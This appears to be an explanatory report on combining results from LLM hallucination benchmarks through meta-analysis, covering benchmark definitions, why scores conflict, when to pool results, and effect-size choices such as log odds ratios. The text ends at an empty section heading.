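# Combining results across hallucination benchmarks with meta-analysis

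## Hallucination benchmarks and why their scores disagree

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent but false or unsupported statements, called hallucinations. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to measure how often models hallucinate and to test whether remedies work. Many benchmarks now exist, and their results often conflict on which models are most reliable and which remedies help. Meta-analysis, a family of statistical methods for combining the results of separate studies, offers a way to work with conflicting results.

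The word "hallucination" covers failures of factuality, which is agreement with the world, and of faithfulness, which is agreement with a source that the user supplies. If a newspaper article misprints the year of an election, a summary that repeats the misprint is faithful but wrong, and one that corrects it is factual but, on a strict reading, unfaithful.

*HalluLens*, a benchmark from 2025, separates hallucination from factuality and concentrates on text that deviates from a model's training data. By that definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, excludes arithmetic slips and failed searches, and requires models to cite sources so that their claims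 can be checked. A hallucination rate therefore depends on the benchmark, since it is the share of a model's outputs, answers or claims that the benchmark counts as false or unsupported.

The judge makes that decision and may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories), or another language model. A mitigation is any change meant to reduce hallucination, such as letting the model retrieve documents, rewording the prompt, changing how the model picks each next word, or training it further. The baseline is the same model without the change.

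### Four kinds of test

The simplest hallucination benchmarks ask short factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 on 42 topics in law, health, software engineering and other fields. The model has no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident and to abstain rather than answer wrongly. A judge model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses not graded correct, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. For the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The set now has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

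*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a test of the same kind. Its 1,000 questions are a corrected selection from an OpenAI set of 4,326, which contained some wrong reference answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the original set, leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones, a question that anyone combining results across benchmarks has to consider.

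Other tests measure faithfulness by giving a model a document and checking its summary against it. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 articles, some very long, using only what each passage contains. Vectara's own commercial classifier scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the whole summary counts as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and reports them separately through an "answer rate". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's own paper, cites limitations in current detection methods and proposes replacing the classifier with a language model that uses human-annotated examples. The larger leaderboard that followed later that year still used the classifier.

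HalluHard is closer to how people use chatbots. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources throughout. In the first three fields, the judge extracts individual claims, fetches the cited source in full where it can, and marks a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. In coding, the judge marks the whole response, which fails if it contains even one invented package or function.

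Fan and colleagues checked this judge against two postgraduate students who labelled more than 120 claims from research answers. On whether a source supported a claim, the judge agreed with the students' consensus 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An older automatic judge that reads only search-result snippets agreed with the consensus 81.8% of the time. Even a careful judge therefore gets about one in eight of these verdicts wrong by human standards. Different hallucination metrics also often agree only weakly with each other.

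Most multiple-choice tests of truthfulness are from an earlier period. The best known is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built from 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. In its multiple-choice form, the score depends on which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability. The test needs no judge because the model writes nothing, but a model can gain points by luck and cannot abstain. Many older experiments on mitigations used TruthfulQA, so it still matters to anyone who collects past results.

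### The same models on different tests

Several models from the second half of 2025 have scores on more than one of these tests. The rates below, all measured without web search, come from Jackson et al., Vectara, and Fan et al.

| Model | Rate on another test | Rate on HalluHard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 81% (AA-Omniscience) | 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% (AA-Omniscience) | 79.5% |
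| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% (Vectara) | 61.9% |

Differences in difficulty could explain the third row but not the first two, where the order of the models reverses. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 on short questions and a clearly higher one in long conversations. The two teams ran GPT-5 at different reasoning settings, but even with reasoning switched off, its HalluHard rate of 71.8% is lower than Haiku's. Abstention is a more likely cause. Haiku answered only 16% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, so its low hallucination rate means that it declined to answer most of the others. Models have much less occasion to abstain when writing a long answer with citations, and Fan and colleagues found considerably more abstention in a short-question experiment than in their open-ended conversations.

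Hallucination scores still disagree for newer models. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience v1.1 leaderboard, at 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used an older question set, so the 4% and the 51% are not strictly comparable. On that older set, it also recorded a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. By the formula, this means only that the model almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, so a model that knows next to nothing could get the same score.

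### Chance error and odds

Part of any gap between two scores is luck in which questions the test happened to contain. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, hallucinated in 25.7% of 600 coding responses on HalluHard, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. (The true figure is probably somewhat larger, because the responses come in threes from 200 conversations and are not independent.)

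A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it, here from 22% to 29%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions of the same kind, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true rate. The interval accounts only for chance error, so a biased judge or a wrong answer key can shift the whole interval away from the true rate.

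The odds of hallucination are the number of outputs with a hallucination divided by the number without one, or *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the hallucination rate. A rate of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, and a rate of 20% to odds of 0.25. Odds make it easier to compare changes across tests of different difficulty. A mitigation cannot lower a 4% rate by ten percentage points, but it can halve the odds from any starting point.

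### Why averages and win counts mislead

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search, a common mitigation. The table gives the models' hallucination rates in each field.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
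| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The bottom row is an unweighted mean of three per-claim rates and one per-response rate, so it is neither the share of claims nor the share of responses that contain hallucinations. Search halves this mean for Claude, but almost all of the improvement came from research and medicine. Search helped Claude somewhat in law and did not help it in coding. For GPT-5.2, law was the only field where search did not help.

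Averages across benchmarks are worse, because the result depends on which benchmarks the reviewer includes. The mean hallucination rates of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 over AA-Omniscience and HalluHard are about 73% and 53%, which favours Haiku. If the reviewer added three more tests on which the two models scored as they do on HalluHard, GPT-5 would have the lower mean.

A raw average can even reverse the apparent effect of a mitigation. Suppose a reviewer groups rates only by whether the model had web search. Claude Opus 4.5 with search on HalluHard (30.2%) would then be compared with Gemini 3 Pro without search on Vectara's summaries (13.6%), and search would seem to more than double hallucination. To avoid this, an analyst first compares each model with its own baseline on the same test, then combines the differences. In this report, a "comparison" is a test of one model on one benchmark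 with and without one mitigation.

Counting wins is popular because it is easy, and it does account for the baselines. Search lowered the rate in six of the eight comparisons above. But the count treats a fall of 54 points the same as a fall of 12 points. It also treats the two rises, of only 2.1 and 3.3 points, as evidence against search. The standard errors of those two differences are roughly 1.7 and 2.6 points, even on the generous assumption that all claims and responses are independent, so chance could account for either rise.

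Some reviewers count only statistically significant results, meaning differences of at least about two standard errors. This can do more harm than counting every result. Suppose a mitigation lowers the true hallucination rate from 30% to 25%, and several research teams each test it on 200 questions with the mitigation and 200 without. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so only around one team in five would find a significant fall. A reviewer with ten such studies would typically count two successes and eight failures, and might well conclude that the mitigation does not work. Pooling the ten studies reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points, so a five-point fall would very likely be significant.

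### What meta-analysis adds

Meta-analysis generalises that last step. The analyst expresses the result of each comparison as an effect size, which measures how much the mitigation changed the outcome on a shared scale, and gives its standard error. More precise results then get more weight in the average. The analyst also estimates how much the true effects vary between comparisons and looks for signs that unfavourable results are missing from the literature.

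Meta-analysis came from medicine and psychology. In 1904 the statistician Karl Pearson combined figures on typhoid inoculation from several groups of soldiers, most of them too small to give a conclusive result alone. Gene Glass, an American researcher in education and psychology, coined the term "meta-analysis" in 1976, and he and Mary Lee Smith soon used the method to combine hundreds of studies of psychotherapy. Medical researchers now routinely use it to combine clinical trials.

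Hallucination benchmarks measure different outcomes, unlike trials of a heart drug, which usually have some outcome in common, such as deaths or heart attacks. One benchmark counts wrong answers to short questions, another counts flawed summaries, and a third counts claims that a cited source does not support. Each also has its own judge. It is therefore unclear what their combined results can show about a mitigation.

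## Deciding which results can be combined

What a combined result can show depends on the question the reviewer set out to answer, so medical reviewers write the question down before they look at any findings. The handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, describes the usual scheme for doing this in the chapter *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped* (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024). The scheme has four parts: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. A reviewer might ask whether adults who have had a heart attack (the population) are less likely to die (the outcome) if they take a statin (the intervention) than if they take a placebo (the comparator).

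The plan also states which variants of each part the reviewer will group together, such as different doses of the drug. McKenzie and colleagues advise making these choices without knowing the results. A reviewer who has already seen the results could unintentionally define the groups so that they include the favourable studies.

### The four-part question for benchmarks

In a review of hallucination tests, the population is the models and the questions they answer. Both need limits, because a method that reduces hallucination in a small model answering obscure trivia may do little for a much larger one writing legal memos.

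In a meta-analysis of hallucination benchmarks, the intervention is the mitigation. "Retrieval" alone can mean a live web search, a search of a fixed medical library, or a passage that the researchers picked by hand and put in the prompt. A hand-picked passage usually contains the answer, which makes the task easier.

The comparator is the baseline, which here means the runs without retrieval. If researchers tell the model to abstain when unsure only in the runs with retrieval, the comparison measures the combined effect of retrieval and the instruction. Using the instruction in both sets of runs is less of a problem, although it may make the effect of retrieval larger or smaller.

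In a meta-analysis of hallucination benchmarks, the outcome is the kind of hallucination measured. The reviewer has to decide whether an error is a false statement or one that a given source does not support, whether the rate is calculated over answers, claims or whole responses, and how to treat abstentions.

The outcome determines which results go into the same average, but it should rarely determine whether a study enters the review. McKenzie and colleagues warn that dropping studies for not reporting an outcome may let selective reporting distort the result, since the researchers may have measured the outcome and left it out. A paper on retrieval that reports only accuracy therefore stays in the review, and the reviewer tries to recover the number of wrong answers from the researchers or from their published outputs.

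### A narrow question and a broad one

The table works through two questions about retrieval.

| | Narrow question | Broad question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Models released since 2025, in conversations about law, research or medicine | Any language model, on any factual task |
| Mitigation | Live web search | Retrieved text of any kind |
| Baseline | Same model without search | Same model without retrieved text |
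| Outcome | Share of claims with a wrong reference or without support in the cited source | Any rate of false or unsupported output |
| Admits | Six of the eight search comparisons on HalluHard | All eight; short-question tests such as SimpleQA Verified, run with and without search; older retrieval experiments on TruthfulQA |
| Excludes | HalluHard's coding questions, where the judge marks whole responses; all short-question tests | Other mitigations; a small model with retrieval against a larger one without; Vectara's summaries, where the model has the document in every run |

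The narrow question has a clear answer, but the six comparisons come from two models, one benchmark and one judge, so they can't show whether search would help a third model or whether a different judge would agree. The broad question brings in far more evidence but mixes wrong answers to trivia with badly sourced legal claims. McKenzie and colleagues suggest planning for both, with specific groups and a broader one to use if the specific groups contain too few studies.

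### Apples and oranges

One objection to the broad question is that an average of unlike results, of apples and oranges, describes none of them. Meta-analysis has faced this objection almost since the term was coined. In 1977, Smith and Glass pooled studies of psychotherapy that covered different therapies, patients and outcomes, from anxiety to achievement at school or work. The British psychologist Hans Eysenck replied in 1978 with a short article called "An Exercise in Mega-Silliness", which made the narrower complaint that good and bad studies were being pooled alike.

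Glass answered that the results of identical studies would differ only by chance, so the studies that need combining are the ones that differ. The textbook chapter *When Does it Make Sense to Perform a Meta-Analysis?* reports that Robert Rosenthal, another early advocate, said combining apples and oranges makes sense if the goal is a fruit salad. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that a set of differing studies can answer questions that no single study addressed, such as whether an effect holds across many populations.

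HalluHard's results give reasons both for and against averaging across fields. Web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's mean hallucination rate by 30 points, but the change in each of the four fields was not close to 30, and search did not help in coding. A programmer who relied on the mean would be badly misled, but a company that has to turn search on or off for all its customers needs a single average.

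Even the company needs an average over its own customers' questions. A pooled estimate averages over whatever researchers happened to test, with more weight on what they tested more precisely. If most of the customers ask about code, they will see little of the 30-point improvement. The fruit-salad reply is therefore weaker for benchmarks than it sounds, because nobody chose the mix of benchmarks to match the questions people ask.

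The reply also takes for granted that everything in the bowl is fruit. For hallucination benchmarks, researchers have tested that assumption in several ways.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six types of automatic metric on four datasets, using 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They also checked the main metrics against human labels on five sets of responses. The table gives the agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56.

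| Metric | How it works | Average agreement | Range over the five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | A language model classifies the response | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Ensemble | Combines the five other metrics | 0.72 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Q² | Turns the response into questions and checks the answers against the source | 0.68 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Critic | A classifier trained on dialogue | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 |
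| Knowledge-BertScore | Measures similarity in meaning to the source | 0.65 | 0.43–0.83 |
| UniEval consistency | A pretrained evaluator of factual consistency | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

The figures for the GPT-4 judge and Critic use a different measure of accuracy from the rest, so small gaps between metrics mean little. The ranges are more informative. Critic did well on the three dialogue sets that resembled its training data and no better than chance on the other two. On one set of 2,950 responses, the UniEval evaluator labelled all but one as hallucinations, yet it still scored fairly well because most of the responses were hallucinations.

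The metrics also correlated weakly with one another, and on some of the data UniEval's scores moderately contradicted the GPT-4 judge's. Abstention was one source of conflict. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their Knowledge-BertScore but raised their scores from Critic and the GPT-4 judge.

Results from weakly correlated metrics may still be combinable, because a meta-analysis pools the effects of mitigations rather than the scores themselves. Two metrics can disagree about individual responses and still agree that a mitigation helps. Kulkarni and colleagues tested instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. On TruthfulQA, all nine metrics showed a significant difference between the tuned and untuned models. On a dialogue dataset, seven did, while Knowledge-BertScore and a measure of word overlap did not. The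 choice of metric therefore affected whether the difference was significant in a minority of cases, which is a reason to record the metric for every comparison and to distrust results that rest on word overlap alone. Most of these metrics are older and cruder than the judges used on current benchmarks, so the finding applies mainly to older results.

Tasks can rank models differently even when the same team designs them. In one *HalluLens* task, models write long answers about topics from Wikipedia. In another, they get questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented plant or bookshop. GPT-4o had the highest share of supported claims in the long answers among 13 models, at 71%, but it ranked tenth on the other task because it described the invented things as real 42% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B did this least often, at 7%, but only 57% of the claims in its long answers were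 supported.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. It was 0.59 between the two versions of the task with invented things, but only 0.33, calculated from the published scores, between that task and the share of supported claims in long answers. Both figures are rough because they are based on 13 models, but they suggest that knowing facts and recognising the limits of one's knowledge are partly separate abilities, and a mitigation could easily improve one without the other.

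*HalluLens* argues that TruthfulQA, often used as a hallucination benchmark, measures factuality instead. Models learn the misconceptions it tests from their training data, so repeating them is not hallucination by the paper's definition. Some of the benchmark's answers have also gone out of date. The answer key lists recreational cannabis as illegal throughout Asia, for example, but Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the benchmark appeared.

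The team's complaint about scoring applies under any definition. It judged that more than 200 of the answers marked wrong for Llama 3.1 405B on the multiple-choice version, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. That figure comes from letting the model write full answers, so part of it reflects the difference between writing an answer and choosing one from a list. Still, scoring errors on that scale can hide much of a mitigation's real effect. A review of factual errors can include TruthfulQA results, preferably as a separate group, but a review of whether models depart from their training data or their sources should leave them out.

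### Whether mitigations work equally on every kind of error

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, the study most relevant to pooling, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

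The team then sorted wrong answers by asking each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and the settings that control how the model selects words. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If no version produced the right answer, they called the error a confabulation, unless the model had expressed uncertainty at some point. They classed those remaining errors as expressed uncertainty and did not count them as hallucination.

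Seven mitigation methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, still less than their rate for illusions. Some of the gap arises because a confabulation is defined as an error that rephrasing cannot fix, but Kim and colleagues point out that the gap also appears for methods that do no rephrasing. They tested only two fairly small models, on short factual questions.

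Suppose that two-thirds of the detected errors on one benchmark are semantic illusions and one-third are confabulations, and that another benchmark has the opposite mix. The same seven methods would correct about 21% of the errors on the first benchmark and 12% on the second. These results would appear to conflict in a meta-analysis, even though the methods corrected each kind of error at the same rate on both benchmarks.

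The mix of errors also depends on the prompt. When one of the test instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Two teams could use the same questions and model and still count different errors because only one of them gave the model that option.

### Whether frequent errors are the serious ones

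Even a well-defined rate can be the wrong outcome for the reader of a review. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the rest were flagged for citations that the researchers could not verify. In 78 responses, the only fault was a citation that went unchecked because a database request failed.

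The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 27 percentage points for any hallucination to 6 for consequential ones. GPT-4o's odds of producing some hallucination were about nine times those of Claude Opus 4.5, but its odds of producing a consequential one were only 1.3 times as high. The two measures rank the models in the same order except that two neighbours in the middle swap places, so Allaf and Ozcan overstate their result when they write that the measures rank the models differently. The choice of measure mainly changes the size of the differences between models, which is what a meta-analysis estimates.

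The two researchers devised the severity categories themselves and added them after the main analysis. The benchmark is also designed to provoke errors and has 45 questions that mention something invented, so the 13% figure means little outside this study. The warning about outcomes applies more widely, because a mitigation that mostly removed bad citations would sharply reduce the overall rate but barely reduce the dangerous errors. A medical review should therefore extract both the overall rate and the rate of dangerous errors wherever studies report them.

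### Reviewers who declined to pool

Some reviewers decide not to calculate an average at all because of such differences. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, screened 1,209 records and kept 21 sources, but did not pool the results because the sources differed in design, model, setting, outcome measure and definition of hallucination. JBI, an Australian organisation that trains researchers in evidence synthesis, likewise asks in its guidance for substantial justification before reviewers combine studies that differ in participants, treatments or outcomes.

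Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, think reviewers give up on combining studies too easily. They argue that meta-analysis would be impossible if studies had to match perfectly. For example, they would combine trials of telehealth for diabetes with trials of telehealth for chronic lung disease, because the overall value of telehealth is a sensible question, and then test whether the effect varies by disease. On this view, reviewers should model and explain variation between studies.

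Heydari and Alavi were right not to pool, and they had a stronger reason than the differences they list. Sixteen of their 21 sources were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces, which contain no new effect to combine. Of the five empirical studies, two tested retrieval. One found that it gave better answers to urology questions in 88.5% of cases, and the other reported a 43.8% improvement in the factual accuracy of models that interpret medical images. The first figure is the share of cases in which retrieval did better, while the second is a change in accuracy. No method can explain the variation between two results that differ in nearly every respect. Deeks and colleagues add that a random-effects model estimates the spread of true effects poorly when there are few studies, and that reviewers who use one still have to look for causes of the variation.

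Reviewers may decline to pool results even when they have many studies. Wu (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found 157 studies of retrieval in health care and also chose to map them rather than pool their results, because tasks, data sources and outcomes varied. That review examined how researchers evaluate such systems, which doesn't require a pooled effect. A reviewer who wanted to know whether retrieval reduces unsupported medical claims could start with the 41 studies that assessed how well answers matched the retrieved evidence. Many might have to be excluded because they lack a proper baseline, but the rest could be enough for the approach that Brini and Leung recommend.

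### When to pool

The following rule draws these points together. It assumes that the reviewer has fixed the four-part question and the groups before seeing any results.

| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pool in one analysis | The mitigation is the same, each model has its own baseline, and the tests count the same kind of error in the same unit | Web search and unsupported claims in law, research and medicine |
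| Pool by subgroup | Mitigation and baseline match, but the kind of error, the unit or the type of judge differs, and each group has about five comparisons or more | Retrieval on short questions in one group and on long, cited answers in another |
| Do not pool | The mitigations have little in common, the baseline is a different model, the tests treat abstention in opposite ways that the reviewer cannot undo, or there are only a few dissimilar comparisons | The two medical retrieval studies above |

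Five studies is a rough minimum. Deeks and colleagues give five as an example of a reasonable number for estimating the range of true effects. Explaining why the effects vary takes more studies, and Brini and Leung cite a rule of thumb of ten for each characteristic that a reviewer wants to test as a cause of the variation.

When it is unclear whether results can be combined, it helps to write out the sentence that would report the pooled number, such as "On average, web search changes the odds that a claim lacks support by this much." If the outcome can only be described accurately as "hallucination, in one sense or another", the results belong in separate groups. An overall average across those groups is still legitimate for a decision that covers all of them, like that of the company with the search switch, but the group results should appear beside it.

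The review still includes results that the reviewer does not pool. A table can list each comparison with its effect, standard error and definition of hallucination, so that a later reviewer with more studies can combine them.

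## Putting different scores on one scale

Even results that belong in the same group rarely come in the same form. One paper reports that a mitigation cut hallucinations by 15 percentage points, another that it removed three-quarters of them, and a third that a judge's average score rose from 6.1 to 6.8. Before pooling these results, the reviewer converts them all to the same type of effect size, and the choice of type can change the conclusion.

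### One result in four forms

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide a simple case in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. They had the open-weight model Qwen3-14B check 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital for errors such as a wrong dose. The model reviewed each prescription twice, once without the drugs' package inserts and once with the relevant parts of them in the prompt. Two senior pharmacists recorded a hallucination wherever the model contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance. They did not grade severity, and they checked only the problems the model explicitly raised, so the true hallucination rates are probably higher.

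Without the inserts, 42 of the 213 reviews contained a hallucination (19.7%), compared with 10 with them (4.7%). In the formulas below, *p*₀ is the baseline rate and *p*₁ is the rate with the mitigation. In medicine, "risk" means the probability of an event.

| Effect size | Formula | Prescription study |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | *p*₁ − *p*₀ | −15.0 points |
| Risk ratio | *p*₁ / *p*₀ | 0.24 |
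| Odds ratio | [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] | 0.20 |
| Log odds ratio | ln(odds ratio) | −1.61 |

The risk ratio of 0.24 corresponds to the 76% reduction that Liu and colleagues report. The odds fell from 42/171 (0.25) to 10/203 (0.05), which gives the odds ratio of 0.20. The last row is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is zero when a mitigation has no effect and negative when it reduces hallucination.

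Analysts pool ratios as logarithms because the ratio scale is lopsided. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) gives the example of one study in which the odds halve and another in which they double. These results should cancel out. The ratios, 0.5 and 2, average to 1.25, but their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to zero.

The log odds ratio also works for papers that count successes instead of failures. If Liu and colleagues had counted the reviews without a hallucination, the log odds ratio would have been +1.61 instead of −1.61, and the meta-analyst would only have to flip the sign. With the risk ratio, the size of the effect changes too. Reviews without a hallucination rose from 171 to 203, a ratio of 1.19, so the same result could be reported as a 19% rise in clean reviews or a 76% fall in hallucinated ones.

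The formula fails if any of the four counts is zero, for example because a model made no errors with the mitigation. Analysts usually fix this by adding one half to each count. If neither run contains any errors, they leave the comparison out because it provides no information about the ratio.

Studies that run both versions on the same items allow a second kind of odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for the first. In the prescription study, 33 prescriptions had a hallucination only without the inserts and one had a hallucination only with them. The matched-pairs odds ratio is 1/33, or 0.03. It describes the effect on an individual prescription, while the figure of 0.20 describes the change in the overall rate. Both are legitimate, but a reviewer who took 0.03 from this study and ordinary odds ratios from the others would make the inserts look far more effective than they were. (The pairing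 also affects the standard error.)

### Why the starting rate matters

The same odds ratio changes a rate by different amounts depending on the baseline rate, *p*₀. The new rate is *p*₁ = OR × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀ + OR × *p*₀), where OR is the odds ratio. The table applies an odds ratio of 0.5 to four baselines.

| Baseline rate | Rate with mitigation | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
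| 4% | 2.0% | −2.0 points | 0.51 |
| 20% | 11.1% | −8.9 points | 0.56 |
| 60% | 42.9% | −17.1 points | 0.71 |
| 90% | 81.8% | −8.2 points | 0.91 |

The odds halve in every row, yet the fall in percentage points is almost nine times as large from a 60% baseline as from a 4% baseline. Averaging those two falls gives 9.6 points, which is wrong for both benchmarks. Adding another benchmark with a 60% baseline would raise the average, even though the mitigation was no better. Baselines on current hallucination tests run from a few percent to over 80%, so an average of percentage-point changes mostly reflects how hard the chosen benchmarks are.

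This argument assumes that a mitigation changes the odds by a similar factor everywhere, which has to be checked against data. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews using all three measures. They compared I-squared, the share of the variation between results that is due to real differences rather than chance. Apart from the many meta-analyses where I-squared was close to zero, the most common values were around 70% for risk differences and 50% for both ratios. Critics of earlier comparisons had objected that tests for unequal effects tend to give a positive result more often for risk differences than for odds ratios. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that I-squared also has weaknesses, and offer their finding only as supporting evidence.

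Deeks and colleagues recommend pooling ratios and then translating the result into percentage points for a stated baseline. If the odds ratio from the prescription study held elsewhere, a hospital whose model hallucinated in 40% of reviews could expect that rate to fall to about 12% with the inserts, and one that started at 10% could expect about 2%. The translation also helps prevent the common mistake of reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio. For example, in the last row of the table, the odds halve but the rate falls by only about a tenth.

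In medical data, risk ratios are about as consistent as odds ratios and easier to understand. But the log odds ratio is the better default for hallucination benchmarks, where baseline rates are often high. From a baseline of 66%, even a mitigation that made every answer wrong would have a risk ratio of only about 1.5. The log odds ratio has no such ceiling, and its size is the same whether a paper counts errors or their absence.

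### Claims and graded scores

All four measures need a yes/no label, which can apply to a whole answer, a summary or, as in most of HalluHard, a single claim. Some papers report claim-level precision, the share of claims that the judge finds supported. The hallucination rate is one minus this precision.

Using claims as the unit of comparison is a problem because a mitigation can change the number of claims. Suppose a model writes 100 answers containing 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. When told to be brief, it writes 100 answers containing 500 claims, 100 of them false. The share of false claims is 20% both times, so the odds ratio is 1, but the number of false claims per answer has halved from two to one.

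Medical analysts use the rate ratio, (*E*₁/*T*₁) / (*E*₀/*T*₀), for events that can happen repeatedly to the same person, such as seizures. Here *E* would be the number of false claims and *T* the number of answers, and the rate ratio is 0.5. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular sentence needs the share of claims that are false, while an editor who has to correct every error cares more about the number per answer. Neither figure shows that the brief answers also contain half as many true claims.

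The prescription study shows how much the unit matters. Without the inserts, the model flagged 101 possible problems, 42 of them hallucinated. With the inserts, it flagged 94, 10 of them hallucinated. Counting per flagged problem instead of per prescription doubles the risk difference to −30.9 points but changes the odds ratio only from 0.20 to 0.17.

Some judges give graded scores, such as marks out of ten for accuracy. The usual effect size for these scores is the standardised mean difference, *d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*SD*, where *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the mean scores with and without the mitigation and *SD* is the standard deviation of the scores across questions. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, so results from a ten-point scale can be compared with results from a hundred-point scale. If one judge gives high marks for accuracy and another gives high marks for error, the reviewer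 first reverses one set of scores.

Researchers often test both versions on the same questions and report only the standard deviation of the differences. Sertkan, Althammer and Hofstätter (2023), in *Ranger*, a software toolkit for meta-analysis of language benchmarks, calculate the standard deviation of the scores themselves by dividing that figure by √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. They also multiply *d* by 1 − 3/(4(*n* − 1) − 1), where *n* is the number of questions, because *d* is slightly exaggerated in small samples. The corrected value is called Hedges' *g*. With 50 questions, it is 1.5% lower than *d*.

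A more serious problem is that *d* depends on which questions are in the benchmark. Suppose a mitigation adds half a mark to every answer. *d* would be 0.2 on a benchmark of easy and hard questions where scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 marks, but 0.5 on one with only hard questions where the standard deviation is 1 mark. Using *d* means assuming that standard deviations differ only because the scales do, as Higgins and colleagues point out. Filtering questions by difficulty breaks that assumption, as happened when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. If several benchmarks use the same judge and scale, the plain difference in means is safer. Otherwise, the reviewer can divide the difference by one standard deviation taken from a large outside sample.

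Multiplying a log odds ratio by √3/π, about 0.55, converts it to a standardised mean difference, and dividing does the reverse. The prescription study's log odds ratio of −1.61 becomes −0.89. The conversion assumes that each label comes from applying a cutoff to a roughly bell-shaped score, and that the scores have the same spread in both runs. Vectara's classifier does apply a cutoff, at 0.5, but a pharmacist looking for contradictions may not be doing anything similar.

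A shortcut is to code each label as 0 or 1 and calculate *d* directly, as Sertkan and colleagues did with right and wrong answers in a demonstration. For the prescription study this gives −0.47, about half the converted value, so one analysis should not combine the two methods. It is safest to use label counts wherever they exist and convert only results reported solely as graded scores.

### Abstention and the denominator

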